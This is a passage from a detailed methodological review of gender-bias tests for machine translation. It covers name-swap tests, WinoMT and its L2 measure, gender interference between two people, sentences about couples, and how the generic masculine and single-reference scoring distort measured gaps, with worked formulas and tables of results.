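| Asian and Pacific Islander | 82.5 | 79.2 | 3.3 |
| Black | 78.5 | 69.8 | 8.7 |
| Hispanic | 82.6 | 73.0 | 9.6 |

Ethnicity is thus an effect modifier, and a test that used only names like Susan and David would miss most of the gap.

Some of the gap may come from translating the names back. The most common error was a different spelling of the same name, such as Hanna for Hannah. A Russian or Arabic translation can represent Hannah correctly without preserving the final *h*, so translating it back may produce Hanna, which counts as an error. If girls' names have more spellings than boys' names, they will fail this way more often.

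The rarity of some names is another possible explanation. The birth list omits any name given to fewer than ten babies in a group, and it covers 33,876 boys but 26,820 girls, probably because more girls have rare names. Sandoval and colleagues controlled for the system, the language and the sentence, but not for how common a name was. The systems they tested predate 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

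### A name as one step in an inference

When a sentence has two names, a system may have to work out which person a pronoun refers to before it can use a name to choose the pronoun's gender. Zahraei and Emami (2025) test this in *Translate With Care*, using short texts in six languages without gendered pronouns, including Indonesian, Finnish and Turkish. In one Indonesian example, Isabella likes sports, Ali likes music, and *dia* ("he" or "she") wants to be a professional athlete. Isabella's interest in sports suggests that *dia* refers to her, and her name suggests translating it as "she".

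On texts that require this kind of reasoning, the 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right pronoun 89% of the time, and Google Translate from the same year did so 55% of the time. Google Translate wrote "he" in 85% of cases. "He" was correct in about 52% of the texts, so a system that always wrote "he" would have scored almost as well as Google Translate. GPT-4 wrote "he" in 54% and "she" in 44%, close to the correct balance. It must have been using the names, or the titles and family terms that replace them in some of the texts.

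Lower scores are harder to interpret. One version of Meta's NLLB chose the right pronoun in only 22% of the texts, but it left part of the text untranslated in 33%, often the clause with the pronoun. A system can also choose the wrong pronoun without getting a name's gender wrong. In another text, an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares food in zero gravity. GPT-4 wrote "she", presumably because it connected food with the chef. It gave "aunt" the right gender but chose the wrong person.

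Replacing Ali with a second woman's name would separate the two kinds of error. "She" would then be right whichever of the two wanted to be an athlete, and "he" would show that the system had ignored both names.

The test also includes texts that don't show which person a pronoun refers to, such as a Turkish one in which Sally and Adam are rivals and one of them runs faster. Knowing both names doesn't help here. Zahraei and Emami accept only "one" as the translation of the pronoun. This rule is stricter than necessary, because "they" or a repeated "one of them" would be just as faithful, and it accounts for much of GPT-4's low overall score of 36%.

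### What a name swap changes besides gender

Replacing Cristina with Cristian changes the gender, but the new name may also be more or less common, be split into different pieces, or be associated with someone famous. Wang's team found that names can affect the translation of words that have nothing to do with gender. One online system translated "sensational" into Chinese as "startling" when James gave the speech and as "appalling" when Alice did. Across 30 sentences with words like this, the share of favourable translations differed by 17 to 30 percentage points between the highest- and lowest-scoring celebrity names in the three online systems. In the system they examined by gender, however, the averages for men and women were similar. Anyone testing only James and Alice would have mistaken the effect of those particular names for gender bias.

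MT-GenEval avoids these problems by banning first names. A designer who wants to keep first names can copy a control from *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tested whether language models judge emergency patients differently by gender. Besides changing name and gender together, as is usual, it replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name, and separately changed Keisha from female to male without changing the name. In a translation test, replacing one woman's name with another would show how much scores change when gender stays the same. If switching Cristina to Cristian changes scores no more than switching Cristina to another woman's name, the test has not found a gender gap.

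A unisex name lets a test change the gender without changing the name. "Taylor finished her degree" and "Taylor finished his degree" are both natural English, and any difference between their translations must come from the pronoun. Without a pronoun, the same name shows what a system does when it has no good evidence of gender. A single translation is weak evidence of this, since it has to contain one form or the other. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, draw 128 translations of each sentence at random from the model and measure how evenly they split between genders. Their test includes sentences with names, such as "The mechanic Anne called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", but the name always agrees with the pronoun. The test could easily be extended to sentences with Taylor and no pronoun.

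Lists of ordinary men's and women's names should match in frequency and in number of word pieces. The count has to use the vocabulary of the system under test, because BERT keeps "Nancy" whole while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". A long name that the system copies correctly also adds matching characters, which raises chrF++ even if the rest of the translation is no better. Scoring the name separately, and replacing it with the same placeholder in the output and the reference before scoring the rest, would solve this.

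The origin of the names also matters. The test classed Kurosawa and Cocteau as women because it applied American records to foreign names. Automatic tools don't solve this problem. The two common ones that Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) used in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* disagreed about the gender of 3.5% of English names and 13.2% of Persian ones. Records from the country and period in question are a better source.

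Each sentence should appear with several names, since otherwise an odd result could come from the name, the sentence or the combination. The number of names also limits how precise the result can be. If a system either recognises a name or doesn't, all the sentences with that name tend to succeed or fail together. With 100 women's names and an accuracy of 84%, the standard error is then:

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.037

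That is 3.7 points, and adding more sentences wouldn't reduce it. The French system may have scored higher with first names (86%) than with full names (83%) only because the first names happened to be easier.

Sandoval and colleagues ran 179,328 translations but used only 934 names. Their analysis has no term for the individual name, so it probably overstates how certain the results are. If accuracy varies between names with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 4 points for Hispanic names, 5 for Black names and 3 for White names. The 9.6-point gap for Hispanic names would still be unlikely to be chance, the 8.7-point gap for Black names would be borderline, and the 1.4-point gap for White names could easily be chance. Publishing the results for each name would let readers check this and see whether a few names account for most of a gap.

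If more women than men have rare names, a list that matches men's and women's names for frequency leaves out some of the women for whom systems work worst. The gap on a matched list estimates the effect of gender among equally common names. The gap on an unmatched list, with names drawn in proportion to how many people have them, estimates how much worse systems work for women in practice. A test with names should report both figures, because a system could have no gap on the matched list and still get more women's names wrong than men's.

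## Whether one score can judge a sentence about two people

WinoMT is probably the best-known test of gender bias in translation. Its sentences are about two people, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", but it checks the translated gender of only one of them. A system can therefore score well by giving both people the same gender.

### How WinoMT works

Stanovsky and colleagues released WinoMT in 2019, and researchers still use it. Each of its 3,888 English sentences mentions two people by occupation or role and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In the example, the pronoun gives the doctor's gender, so the doctor is the stated person and the nurse is the other person. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral ("they") in 240.

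In a Spanish translation, an alignment program finds the word for "doctor" and a second program identifies its gender. For a female doctor, *la doctora* is scored as right and *el doctor* as wrong, but neither program checks how "nurse" was translated.

The method is reasonably reliable for the person it does check. Native speakers judged 100 translations for each system and language. The programs agreed with them 87% of the time, and the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time. Some mistakes occur because the French and Italian article *l'* can be masculine or feminine.

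The published accuracy has two quirks. It counts a word as wrong if the program cannot identify its gender, and it can include the 240 neutral sentences. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* reports that TowerInstruct, an open translation model, got 72.9% of the masculine sentences and 52.0% of the feminine ones right in Italian, but only 58.6% overall. Those figures fit together only if every neutral sentence counts as wrong:

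(0.729 × 1,826 + 0.520 × 1,822) / 3,888 = 0.586

On this scoring, a system that got every "he" and "she" sentence right would reach only 93.8%.

TowerInstruct's results look even worse when the model has to get both versions of a sentence right, one with "he" and one with "she". It got 36.7% of these pairs right. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) applied the same measure to older systems.

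### A high score without knowing who "she" is

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, pointed out a more serious flaw. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the pronoun refers to the developer. A system that gives everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender gets this sentence right, along with every other sentence that has "he" or "she", without working out whom the pronoun refers to.

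To detect this, Saunders and colleagues introduced a measure called L2, the share of sentences in which the other person gets the pronoun's gender. They report only how much L2 changes when they retrain a system, but its ideal value is easy to work out. Take two versions of a sentence that differ only in the pronoun. If the pronoun has no influence on the designer, the designer gets the same gender both times, which matches the pronoun in exactly one version. L2 is then 50%, even for a system that uses the masculine for everyone. If the other person's gender follows the pronoun in a share s of the pairs, and never does the reverse, then:

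L2 = 50% + s/2

The team first retrained a German and a Spanish system on 388 short sentences about one person each, such as "the trainer finished her work", with equal numbers of men and women. Accuracy in German rose from 60.1% to 82.3%, but L2 also rose by 27.4 points. By the formula, the share of pairs in which the other person's gender followed the pronoun's rose by about 55 percentage points. BLEU fell by only 0.3 points, too little to reveal the problem.

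They then tried training on sentences about two people of different genders, with a tag after each person giving that person's gender. The table shows the results with and without similar tags in the test sentences.

| Training sentences | Tag on the stated person in the test | German accuracy, % | Change in L2, points | Spanish accuracy, % | Change in L2, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | No | 60.1 | | 49.6 | |
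| One person | No | 82.3 | +27.4 | 66.3 | +29.7 |
| Two people | Yes, correct | 77.4 | +1.1 | 80.6 | +0.3 |
| Two people | Yes, added by a program | 79.9 | +3.7 | 77.7 | +6.4 |
| Two people | No | 57.5 | −5.8 | 47.9 | −2.5 |

By accuracy alone, the German system trained on single people ranks first, although it changes the gender of the other person in the sentence. The system trained on two people scored 77.4% with almost no change in L2. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because it was given tags showing which person was a man or a woman, and without them it did slightly worse than the original. The automatic tags are a fairer test, since a program had to work out whom the pronoun referred to, and they gave almost the same result.

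The order of the people matters too. In the systems trained on single people, the other person matched the pronoun more often than the stated person did. Saunders and colleagues suggest that these systems simply gave the pronoun's gender to whoever came first, which was the other person in about two thirds of the sentences. Suppose that a system does exactly this and ignores the pronoun for the person who comes second. It gets the stated person right in all the sentences where that person comes first and in half of the rest:

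Accuracy = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67%

L2 = 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 83%

If each person came first equally often, both figures would be 75%, and the same system's accuracy would be 8 points higher.

### When one person's gender spreads to another

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, call this problem gender interference, meaning that the gender given to one person alters the forms used for another. To measure it, they took sentences from GATE and stated everyone's gender in the prompt. For a sentence about a secretary and a boss, the prompt might say to use "she/her" for the secretary and "he/him" for the boss.

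The models, Llama 2 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, followed these instructions less accurately when the two people differed in gender. Accuracy fell most for women, and was up to 24.2 points lower when the other person was a man than when the other person was a woman. A masculine default alone can't explain the difference, because the instructions asked for feminine forms in both cases. If the models were only mixing up the two people, accuracy would fall equally for men and women, so masculine forms probably spread to the other person more easily than feminine ones do.

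The average showed little of this. ChatGPT's accuracy in Spanish was 96.6% on sentences with one ambiguous entity and 94.6% on those with two or more, which looks like a small drop. Accuracy depended less on the number of people than on whether they had the same gender.

Lee and colleagues also ran WinoMT, assigning the other person the gender opposite to the stated one. The table shows their Spanish results. In the first three rows, the model received no information about this assignment, so the last column only shows how often it happened to give the two people different genders.

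| System, English to Spanish | Stated person right, % | Other person given the opposite gender, % |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| NLLB after debiasing | 91.2 | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| ChatGPT, prompt gives the other person's gender | 39.2 | 93.9 |
| ChatGPT, prompt gives both genders | 84.3 | 91.1 |

The debiased model has an excellent score in the first column, but it gave the two people different genders in only 3% of the sentences. Giving both people the same gender doesn't make any single translation wrong, because the English doesn't specify the other person's gender. But the pattern across thousands of sentences shows that the model has learned to give people who appear together the same gender.

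ChatGPT shows the same problem in reverse. When the prompt specified only the other person's gender, accuracy on the person whose gender the sentence stated fell from 62.4% to 39.2%. Specifying both genders in the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the sentence already gave one of them.

Lee and colleagues take any figure below 50% in the last column as a sign that a model copies the stated person's gender. This is convincing for NLLB but not for ChatGPT, because WinoMT counts words whose gender it can't identify as wrong. With TowerInstruct in Italian, 12.8% of the words were of this kind. If the same rate applied here, a model with no interference would score about 44%, close to ChatGPT's 41.6%. Under that assumption, the formula for L2 implies that the other person followed the pronoun in about 5% of ChatGPT's pairs, 22% of NLLB's and 93% of the debiased model's.

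All these models are now obsolete. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* suggests that interference can also occur in natural speech. In one sentence, the model made "adult" feminine, possibly because of the nearby words "woman" and "she", which referred to someone else.

### Couples show the opposite pattern

Sentences about two people of the same gender are not always easier to translate. *Whose wife is it anyway?* (Stewart and Mihalcea, 2024) tested sentences about couples, such as the Spanish *La abogada besó a su esposa* ("The lawyer kissed her wife"). *Su* can mean "his" or "her", so a system has to infer the English pronoun from the feminine *abogada*. Systems often wrote "his wife".

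The test had up to 3,000 sentences each in Spanish, French and Italian. Amazon's service, the best of the three tested, chose the right pronoun for every different-gender couple but for only 51% of same-gender ones. Across all the systems, accuracy on same-gender couples ranged from 15% for sentences about a judge to only 66% for those about an athlete.

A system that ignored the noun for the lawyer and assumed that wives have husbands would also get a perfect score on different-gender couples. It would get every same-gender sentence wrong, so only those sentences test whether a system used the noun.

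These systems date from 2023, but the contrast with Lee and colleagues' results matters for designing any test. A sentence about a secretary and a boss makes a system more likely to give both people the same gender, while a sentence about spouses makes it more likely to give them different genders. If a test averages over both kinds of sentence, the two effects can cancel out.

### Tests of newer systems

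WinoMT never specifies the other person's gender. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) specifies it for both people by using German source sentences, in which both nouns show gender. Each of the 288 sentences is about a man and a woman, for example a female manager who fires a male cleaner because she is angry. A translation that changes either person's gender is therefore an error.

GPT-4o-mini got the manager or her equivalent right in 95.8% of the Spanish translations, compared with 66.8% for Google Translate. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in Russian was only 55.4%. Scoring problems may explain part of the low Russian score, because the alignment program struggled with the German sentences. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that Russian also uses some masculine job titles for women, because the feminine form of a word like "doctor" can sound rude.

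But Kappl scored only the person the pronoun refers to. A system that gave both people the pronoun's gender would again get full marks, even though it would be wrong about one of them in every sentence. Checking the other noun as well would be a small change to the program and would make this one of the better tests of interference.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* offers indirect evidence that interference need not be strong. The study measured attention, or how much a language model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. In pairs that TowerInstruct translated correctly, the part of the model most responsive to "she" gave the pronoun a weight of 0.19 when writing the noun for the person whose gender was stated, but only 0.04 when writing the other person's noun. The difference is in the hoped-for direction, but it was measured only in correct translations, and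 the study did not report which gender the translations gave the other person.

FLORES+Gender, the test by Murillo and colleagues, compares the quality of whole Basque translations, so it can't show which person a system got wrong. There seems to be no published figure for L2 or gender interference in any of today's most widely used models.

### Where the word-overlap rule breaks down

MT-GenEval's word-overlap rule doesn't work for sentences about both men and women. Suppose a text is about a female nurse and a male doctor. The correct Spanish is *la enfermera y el médico*, and the contrastive reference, which swaps both genders, is *el enfermero y la médica*. The words found only in the contrastive reference are *enfermero* and *médica*, so a translation fails if it contains either one. *La* and *el* occur in both references, so they don't affect the result.

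| Output | Nurse | Doctor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *la enfermera y el médico* | Right | Right | Pass |
| *la enfermera y la médica* | Right | Wrong | Fail |
| *el enfermero y el médico* | Wrong | Right | Fail |
| *el enfermero y la médica* | Wrong | Wrong | Fail |
| *la enfermera y la médico* | Right | Wrong | Pass |

The rule gives one verdict for two people, so it treats one mistake and two mistakes alike. It also misses the error in the last row. Some Spanish speakers call a female doctor *la médico*, and only the article shows that she is a woman.

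Marking each whole sentence right or wrong also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose two systems each translate 100 sentences about two people and get the gender of 40 of the 200 people wrong. The first scores 80% if it gets both people wrong in 20 sentences, while the second scores 60% if it gets one person wrong in each of 40 sentences.

The rule doesn't work when a sentence mentions a woman and a man with the same job. If a female doctor comes first and a male doctor second, the correct reference is *la médica y el médico* and the contrastive one is *el médico y la médica*. Both contain the same four gendered words in a different order. No word occurs only in the contrastive reference, so every output passes. Under the stricter score of Merx and colleagues, every output fails, because no word occurs only in the correct reference either.

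### When readers count the wrong number of people

A wrong gender can change how many people a text seems to be about. In an example from *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), an architect thinks her day is going well. If the architect was happy to discuss "his" career in the next sentence, a reader will probably conclude that there are two architects.

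The team had four open models translate 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation. The table compares the results with scores from COMETQE, a quality estimation program.

| Model | COMETQE, range over three languages | Readers counted one person, % |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 81.0 to 85.6 | 77 to 81 |
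| Aya Expanse 8B | 80.1 to 85.0 | 75 to 82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0 to 85.4 | 87 to 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 to 80.5 | 69 to 85 |

EuroLLM had the highest quality score in every language, though its lead was not always significant. Yet readers miscounted the people in about a fifth of its translations. Gemma scored slightly lower, but its translations misled readers much less often. In most of the miscounts, readers counted too many people, which a manual check traced to pronouns of the wrong gender or to a noun that switched between masculine and feminine forms.

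Mohammed and colleagues mention a limitation that could have inflated the error count. In some languages, a masculine job title can refer to a woman, so a reader who thinks a masculine noun and a feminine pronoun refer to two people may be marking ordinary usage as an error. The readers were also volunteers from the team's own research group. Still, all four models were tested on the same texts, and these problems don't obviously explain why Gemma did so much better than EuroLLM.

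Counting people also catches a kind of mistake that WinoMT can miss. If a translation changes the gender of only one pronoun, that pronoun may seem to refer to another person, but WinoMT would not detect the error if the noun still has the right gender. Counting people would miss a translation that turns the architect into a man throughout, because the number of people is still right. Errors in the number of people can have serious consequences. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports from 2023 of asylum applications that failed because a translation had turned "I" into "we".

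### Four combinations of gender, in two orders

A test with two people should score each of them separately. Saunders and colleagues do this by aligning each person's noun with the output. Garg and colleagues link every gendered form to the person it describes, which would also cover adjectives and verbs. Lee and colleagues gave a language model the source, the translation and one person's intended gender, and asked whether the translation was accurate for that person. Its judgments matched human judgments for 93% of 200 Spanish translations. It is less reliable in French, where about 19% of the GATE reference translations it labeled accurate had the wrong gender.

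Their method can also judge synonyms that a list of expected words would miss. In ChatGPT's translations of GATE, accuracy by this method was 94.7% where the output contained the listed words and 79.9% where it didn't. Scoring only the listed words therefore overstated ChatGPT's accuracy.

The test should also include all four combinations of gender and report same-gender and mixed-gender sentences separately. Let A(fm) be the accuracy on women whose companion in the sentence is a man, A(ff) the accuracy on women beside women, and so on. The gender gap G, averaged over both kinds of companion, is:

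G = ½ [A(mm) + A(mf)] − ½ [A(fm) + A(ff)]

Gender interference, N, is the loss of accuracy when the two people differ:

N = ½ [A(mm) + A(ff)] − ½ [A(mf) + A(fm)]

Many tests change one person's gender and keep the other's fixed. If the other person is a man, such a test measures A(mm) − A(fm), which equals G + N. If the other person is a woman, it measures A(mf) − A(ff), which equals G − N. Suppose a system has a gender gap of 5 points and an interference effect of 8. A test with male companions would show a gap of 13 points in favour of men, and one with female companions a gap of 3 points in favour of women. The gender gap is the average of the two results, 13 and −3.

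Sentences about couples need separate figures, because there N is likely to be negative.

Finally, each combination should appear in both orders, so that a model that tends to match the pronoun to the first person doesn't appear to understand the sentence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues labelled WinoMT sentences by whether the stated person was the subject and which person was mentioned most recently. Both features affected how consistently some older models chose a gender. Four combinations in two orders make eight versions of each sentence, which are easy to produce from templates but take a lot of work to write as natural text.

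### Are single-person tests cleaner?

A designer could avoid all this by writing about one person at a time, and there is a good case for doing so. When a system makes the doctor masculine in a WinoMT sentence, it may have ignored "her" or linked "her" to the nurse. The second mistake is understandable. Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* that English programs built to link pronouns to people got only 77% to 84% of WinoMT right. Lee and colleagues also noticed that the pronoun could refer to either person in a few of the sentences.

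*Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2021) uses sentences about only one person, such as "My nurse is a good father", where the nurse has to be a man. The gender cue comes before the occupation in some sentences and after it in others. A model from that period still chose the right gender in only 44% (Urdu) to 73% (German) of the sentences, and it did worse on women in all 20 languages. Confusion with a second person can't explain these errors, so they are stronger evidence of a gender gap than any result from WinoMT.

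A single-person test can reward a system for the same behaviour that causes interference. Lee and colleagues ran their debiased version of NLLB on MT-GenEval's contextual set, where each main sentence is about one individual. In Spanish, its accuracy on women rose from 70.0% to 97.0%, while accuracy on men stayed at about 99%. But the same model gave two people different genders in only 3% of WinoMT sentences. The only sign of a problem on MT-GenEval was a drop in BLEU from 44.3 to 39.8.

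How much this matters depends on how often a text mentions people of different genders close together. Yehudai and colleagues checked 50 sentences from BUG, a collection of natural English sentences that each contain a person's occupation and a gendered pronoun. Only 5 in Hebrew and 17 in French had a competing noun that needed a different gender. The sample is small and BUG is not typical text, but the result suggests that a single-person test covers most such sentences and misses a substantial minority. Single-person sentences are better for measuring the gender gap itself, but a method for reducing that gap should also pass a test that scores both people in two-person sentences before anyone adopts it.

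## Whether an unmarked masculine in the source refers to men

Depending on the context, *los parisinos* means all Parisians or only the men. If it means all Parisians, a test that swaps it for *las parisinas* compares everyone with women rather than men with women. The unmarked masculine also had the most consistent effect of any feature on the gap in FLORES+Gender. Whether that effect indicates bias depends on what the masculine means and what else changes when a test writer replaces it.

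### The masculine as the general form

Linguists call a form marked if it specifies something that its counterpart leaves open. Roman Jakobson, who applied the idea to grammar in the 1930s, gave the example of the Russian words for "donkey". *Oslitsa* means a female donkey, while *osyol* means a donkey of either sex. The unmarked word takes on a narrower meaning when the two are contrasted. If someone asks whether an animal is an *oslitsa* and hears "No, an *osyol*", the animal is male.

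The Royal Spanish Academy's grammar likewise treats the masculine as the unmarked gender in Spanish, so *los parisinos* includes women unless the context rules them out. The Academy considers the longer *los parisinos y las parisinas* generally unnecessary. The Académie Française called writing both forms "useless" in 2002 and said it disrupts reading.

According to *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009), children in French-speaking Switzerland learn at seven or eight that masculine nouns usually refer to men and feminine nouns to women. They don't learn until ten or eleven that the masculine can also refer to everyone.

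Which groups a masculine pronoun can refer to also depends on the language. Davis (2016) consulted native speakers and other experts about groups made up only of women for *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*. A masculine pronoun for such a group is jarringly wrong in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, but people often use one in Hebrew and Arabic, especially in speech. A masculine pronoun in an Arabic test sentence could therefore refer to men, a mixed group or even women.

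### What readers picture

Critics of the grammarians' view, many of them feminist linguists, argue that readers of a masculine form think of men regardless of the rule. Experiments largely support them. In one, published in 2008 as *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, university students read pairs of sentences in French, German or English. The first sentence mentioned a group, as in "The spies came out of the meeting room." The second revealed the gender of one or more members, as in "It was obvious that one of the women was really angry." The students had to decide whether the second sentence could follow the first.

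The experiment used 36 names for groups, 12 stereotypically male, 12 stereotypically female and 12 neutral. In French and German, all were in the masculine plural. Readers in these languages said yes more often when the second sentence mentioned men, and the stereotype made no difference. This was true even of beauticians, although French speakers in an earlier survey had estimated that only 18% of beauticians were men. If readers had taken the masculine plural to include everyone, they should have accepted women as readily as men, at least for the neutral groups. In English, which has no masculine ending on these nouns, the answers followed the stereotypes, and readers accepted men and women equally often for the neutral groups.

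Knowing that "he" can refer to anyone doesn't seem to stop people from reading it as male. Gygax and colleagues cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Janet Hyde in which 84% of American college students knew that "he" could be generic. When they wrote a story about a character introduced with "When a kid goes to school, he often feels excited on the first day", only 21% made the character female. Among schoolchildren, 7% did.

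A much larger experiment complicates the critics' explanation. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) repeated a German study from 2001 that had only 90 participants. The original study found an effect of 0.59 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.04, so the true effect could have been anything from tiny to very large. This time, twelve laboratories asked 2,697 people to name up to three celebrities in each of six categories, such as politicians and singers. The request used the masculine, a neutral wording or one of three forms that explicitly include women, such as *PolitikerInnen*.

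The inclusive forms brought more women to mind than the masculine did, as in 2001. But they also brought more women to mind than the neutral wording did. If the only problem were that masculine forms suggest men, the neutral wording should have worked as well as the inclusive forms. At least part of the effect must therefore come from mentioning women explicitly.

These experiments are good evidence about readers, but they don't settle how to translate *los parisinos*. If a writer uses it to mean all Parisians, a translation that limits the claim to men is wrong, even if some readers of the original picture men. The writer's intended meaning therefore matters more than readers' mental pictures when scoring a translation. The experiments are more relevant to judging a system that has to choose a form itself.

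### More than gender changes in the swap

Some swaps change little except gender, but changing *los parisinos* to *las parisinas* has several other effects.

The new sentence is about a smaller group and contains one more piece of information that could be lost in translation. It also makes a less familiar claim, because the rudeness of Parisians is a cliché, but writers rarely single out the women of Paris for it.

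The feminine form is probably rarer too. Davis judges that masculine plural pronouns are "almost certainly more common in text", because they also cover mixed groups. Davis gives no word count, but the claim is hard to doubt for a noun like *parisinos*. Systems generally translate common words better than rare ones, so they could do worse on the feminine version even if they had learned nothing about women. Besides frequency, Murillo and colleagues mention the masculine's unmarked status as a possible reason for their results. The two are difficult to separate, since a general form is common partly because people use it for everyone.

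All these differences would tend to favour the masculine version, so the gap is not an estimate of how differently a system treats men and women. The gap is still real, because a reader of the Basque gets a worse text about Parisian women whatever the cause.

### The same sentence in Basque

Basque has no gendered endings that could express the difference. According to Basterretxea Santiso, Gondra and Gómez Seibane (2025), in *Grammatical gender agreement in Ondarroa Basque*, western dialects have been reported to mark gender on some adjectives borrowed from Spanish, but only in speech.

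The Spanish sentence about Parisians could be translated into Basque as *Paristarrek egozentrikoak, zakarrak eta harroak izateko fama dute*, "Parisians have a reputation for being self-centred, rude and arrogant". To keep the meaning of *las parisinas*, a translator can add *emakume* ("woman") to make the subject *Emakume paristarrek*. If a system leaves that word out, the translation is fluent but describes Parisians in general instead of Parisian women.

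The score for that omission depends entirely on the reference translation. Suppose two systems translate the masculine version perfectly, and their translations of the feminine version are identical except that one adds *emakume*. TER divides the number of edits by the length of the reference, which has nine words with *emakume* and eight without it. The table shows how much better each system appears to do on the masculine version.

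| Reference for the feminine version | System that omits *emakume*, TER gap | System that adds *emakume*, TER gap |
|---|---|---|
| With *emakume* | 1/9 = 11.1 points | 0 |
| Without *emakume* | 0 | 1/8 = 12.5 points |

With one reference, the system that loses information appears biased. With the other, the accurate system does.

Murillo and colleagues write that they produced the Basque references by hand "with the same modifications" as the sources. This most naturally means that the feminine references mention women, but a Basque translator could reasonably decide that a sentence needs no change. The data are public, so anyone can settle this by counting how many of the roughly 218 pairs with an unmarked masculine have identical references.

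The count matters because the measured gaps are small. The Basque service Elia had a TER gap of about 1.2 points on these pairs, calculated from its overall gap and its interaction effect. If the feminine references average 18 words and include a word for women, each omission of that word adds about 5.6 points to the sentence's TER. Omitting it from 22% of the feminine translations would then produce the whole gap. If most of the references are identical, these omissions can't explain the gap, and Elia must be making other mistakes.

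### Gendered sources with one English reference

Translation into English has the opposite problem, because the tests use one reference for both the masculine and feminine versions. In Multilingual HolisticBias, Costa-jussà and colleagues scored translations of *Tengo amigos huérfanos* and *Tengo amigas huérfanas* against the same sentence, "I have friends who are orphans". NLLB translated the masculine version correctly but turned the feminine one into "I have friends who are widows", which would be a serious mistake whatever the reference. But a system that wrote "I have female friends who are orphans" would also lose points, for keeping the gender given in the Spanish.

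This may explain why Swedish, oddly, had one of the largest gaps, at 13.4 points in spBLEU compared with an average of 3.8. Swedish nouns and adjectives seldom show whether a person is a man or a woman, so a feminine version probably needs an explicit word such as "woman" or "girl". Translating that word correctly lowers the score if the reference has "person" or "children".

The team acknowledged that the masculine word for "friends" can be generic and suggested repeating the analysis without the sentences that use it, although this would leave much less data.

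In another of their examples, the error may come from how common a phrase is instead of its gender. When translating from Spanish into Catalan, NLLB handled the familiar feminine form *Soy ama de casa* ("I'm a housewife") well but turned the less familiar masculine *Soy amo de casa* into "I'm the lord of the house". The team picked its examples to illustrate problems, so they don't show how often either kind of error occurs.

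*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, presents a much larger test with about 6 million sentences in eight languages. The researchers translated sentence patterns, nouns and descriptions separately, and a program combined them. They then used NLLB to translate sentences into English from four languages that mark gender. The masculine versions scored an average of 3.88 points higher in chrF, which works like chrF++ but compares only characters.

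The agreement with the earlier 3.8 is a coincidence, since spBLEU and chrF are different scales and the languages differ. The two results are also not independent, because both come from NLLB. Both papers describe a version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but link to one with 600 million. Both versions date from 2022, so the figures don't show how current systems perform, and there seems to be no published retest with one.

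The gap also varied widely with the kind of description. It was 17.73 points for nationalities, 11.32 for political views, 9.09 for disabilities and other abilities, and lower for age, ethnicity and gender.

The single English reference probably still accounts for part of the 3.88 points. For example, the reference for the Italian sentence *Attualmente sono una bimba messicana* is "I am currently a Mexican kid." A translation ending in "girl" is at least as accurate, but it scores only 82 out of 100 in chrF. "Boy" for the masculine *bimbo* also scores 82, so the penalty creates a gap only if a system uses the neutral "kid" more often for boys than for girls.

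That is plausible if systems, like grammarians, treat the masculine as the general form. To produce the whole gap this way, though, the difference would have to be large. If half the sentences were about kids and each lost 18 points for a gendered word, "kid" would have to be 43 percentage points more common in translations of the masculine versions:

0.5 × 18 × 0.43 ≈ 3.9

So the reference is unlikely to explain everything, and mistakes like the "widows" presumably account for some of the rest.

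### When the gender belongs to the noun

A feminine form doesn't always refer to a woman. "I am a wealthy person" is *Soy una persona rica* in Spanish, whoever is speaking, because *una* and *rica* agree with the feminine noun *persona*, not the speaker. The French word for a guard, *la sentinelle*, is also feminine, though guards were traditionally men.

Tan and colleagues point out that such sentences distorted the earlier test. A program that checks only endings would count *una persona rica* as evidence that the system is biased toward feminine forms, even though *persona* is always grammatically feminine.

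These nouns can also make a gap look smaller when the gendered language is the source. Where a language had no masculine or no feminine translation of a sentence, Costa-jussà and colleagues used a neutral or generic one instead, so that every set had 325 sentences. Some sentences could therefore be identical in both sets, and their scores would not differ. If 40% of the sentences were identical, a gap of 5 points in the others would shrink to 3 points overall.

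The 2024 test avoids the problem by keeping only sentences that have both a masculine and a feminine translation in every language where gender matters. That left 12,628 sentences, or 17% of the evaluation data, with only two nouns, "veteran" and "kid", in the singular and plural. Tan and colleagues write that this lets them measure only the gender of people, not of nouns. They concede that the masculine plurals may still be generic in some languages. In Spanish, for example, *los veteranos* can include women, as *los parisinos* can.

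### Telling the explanations apart

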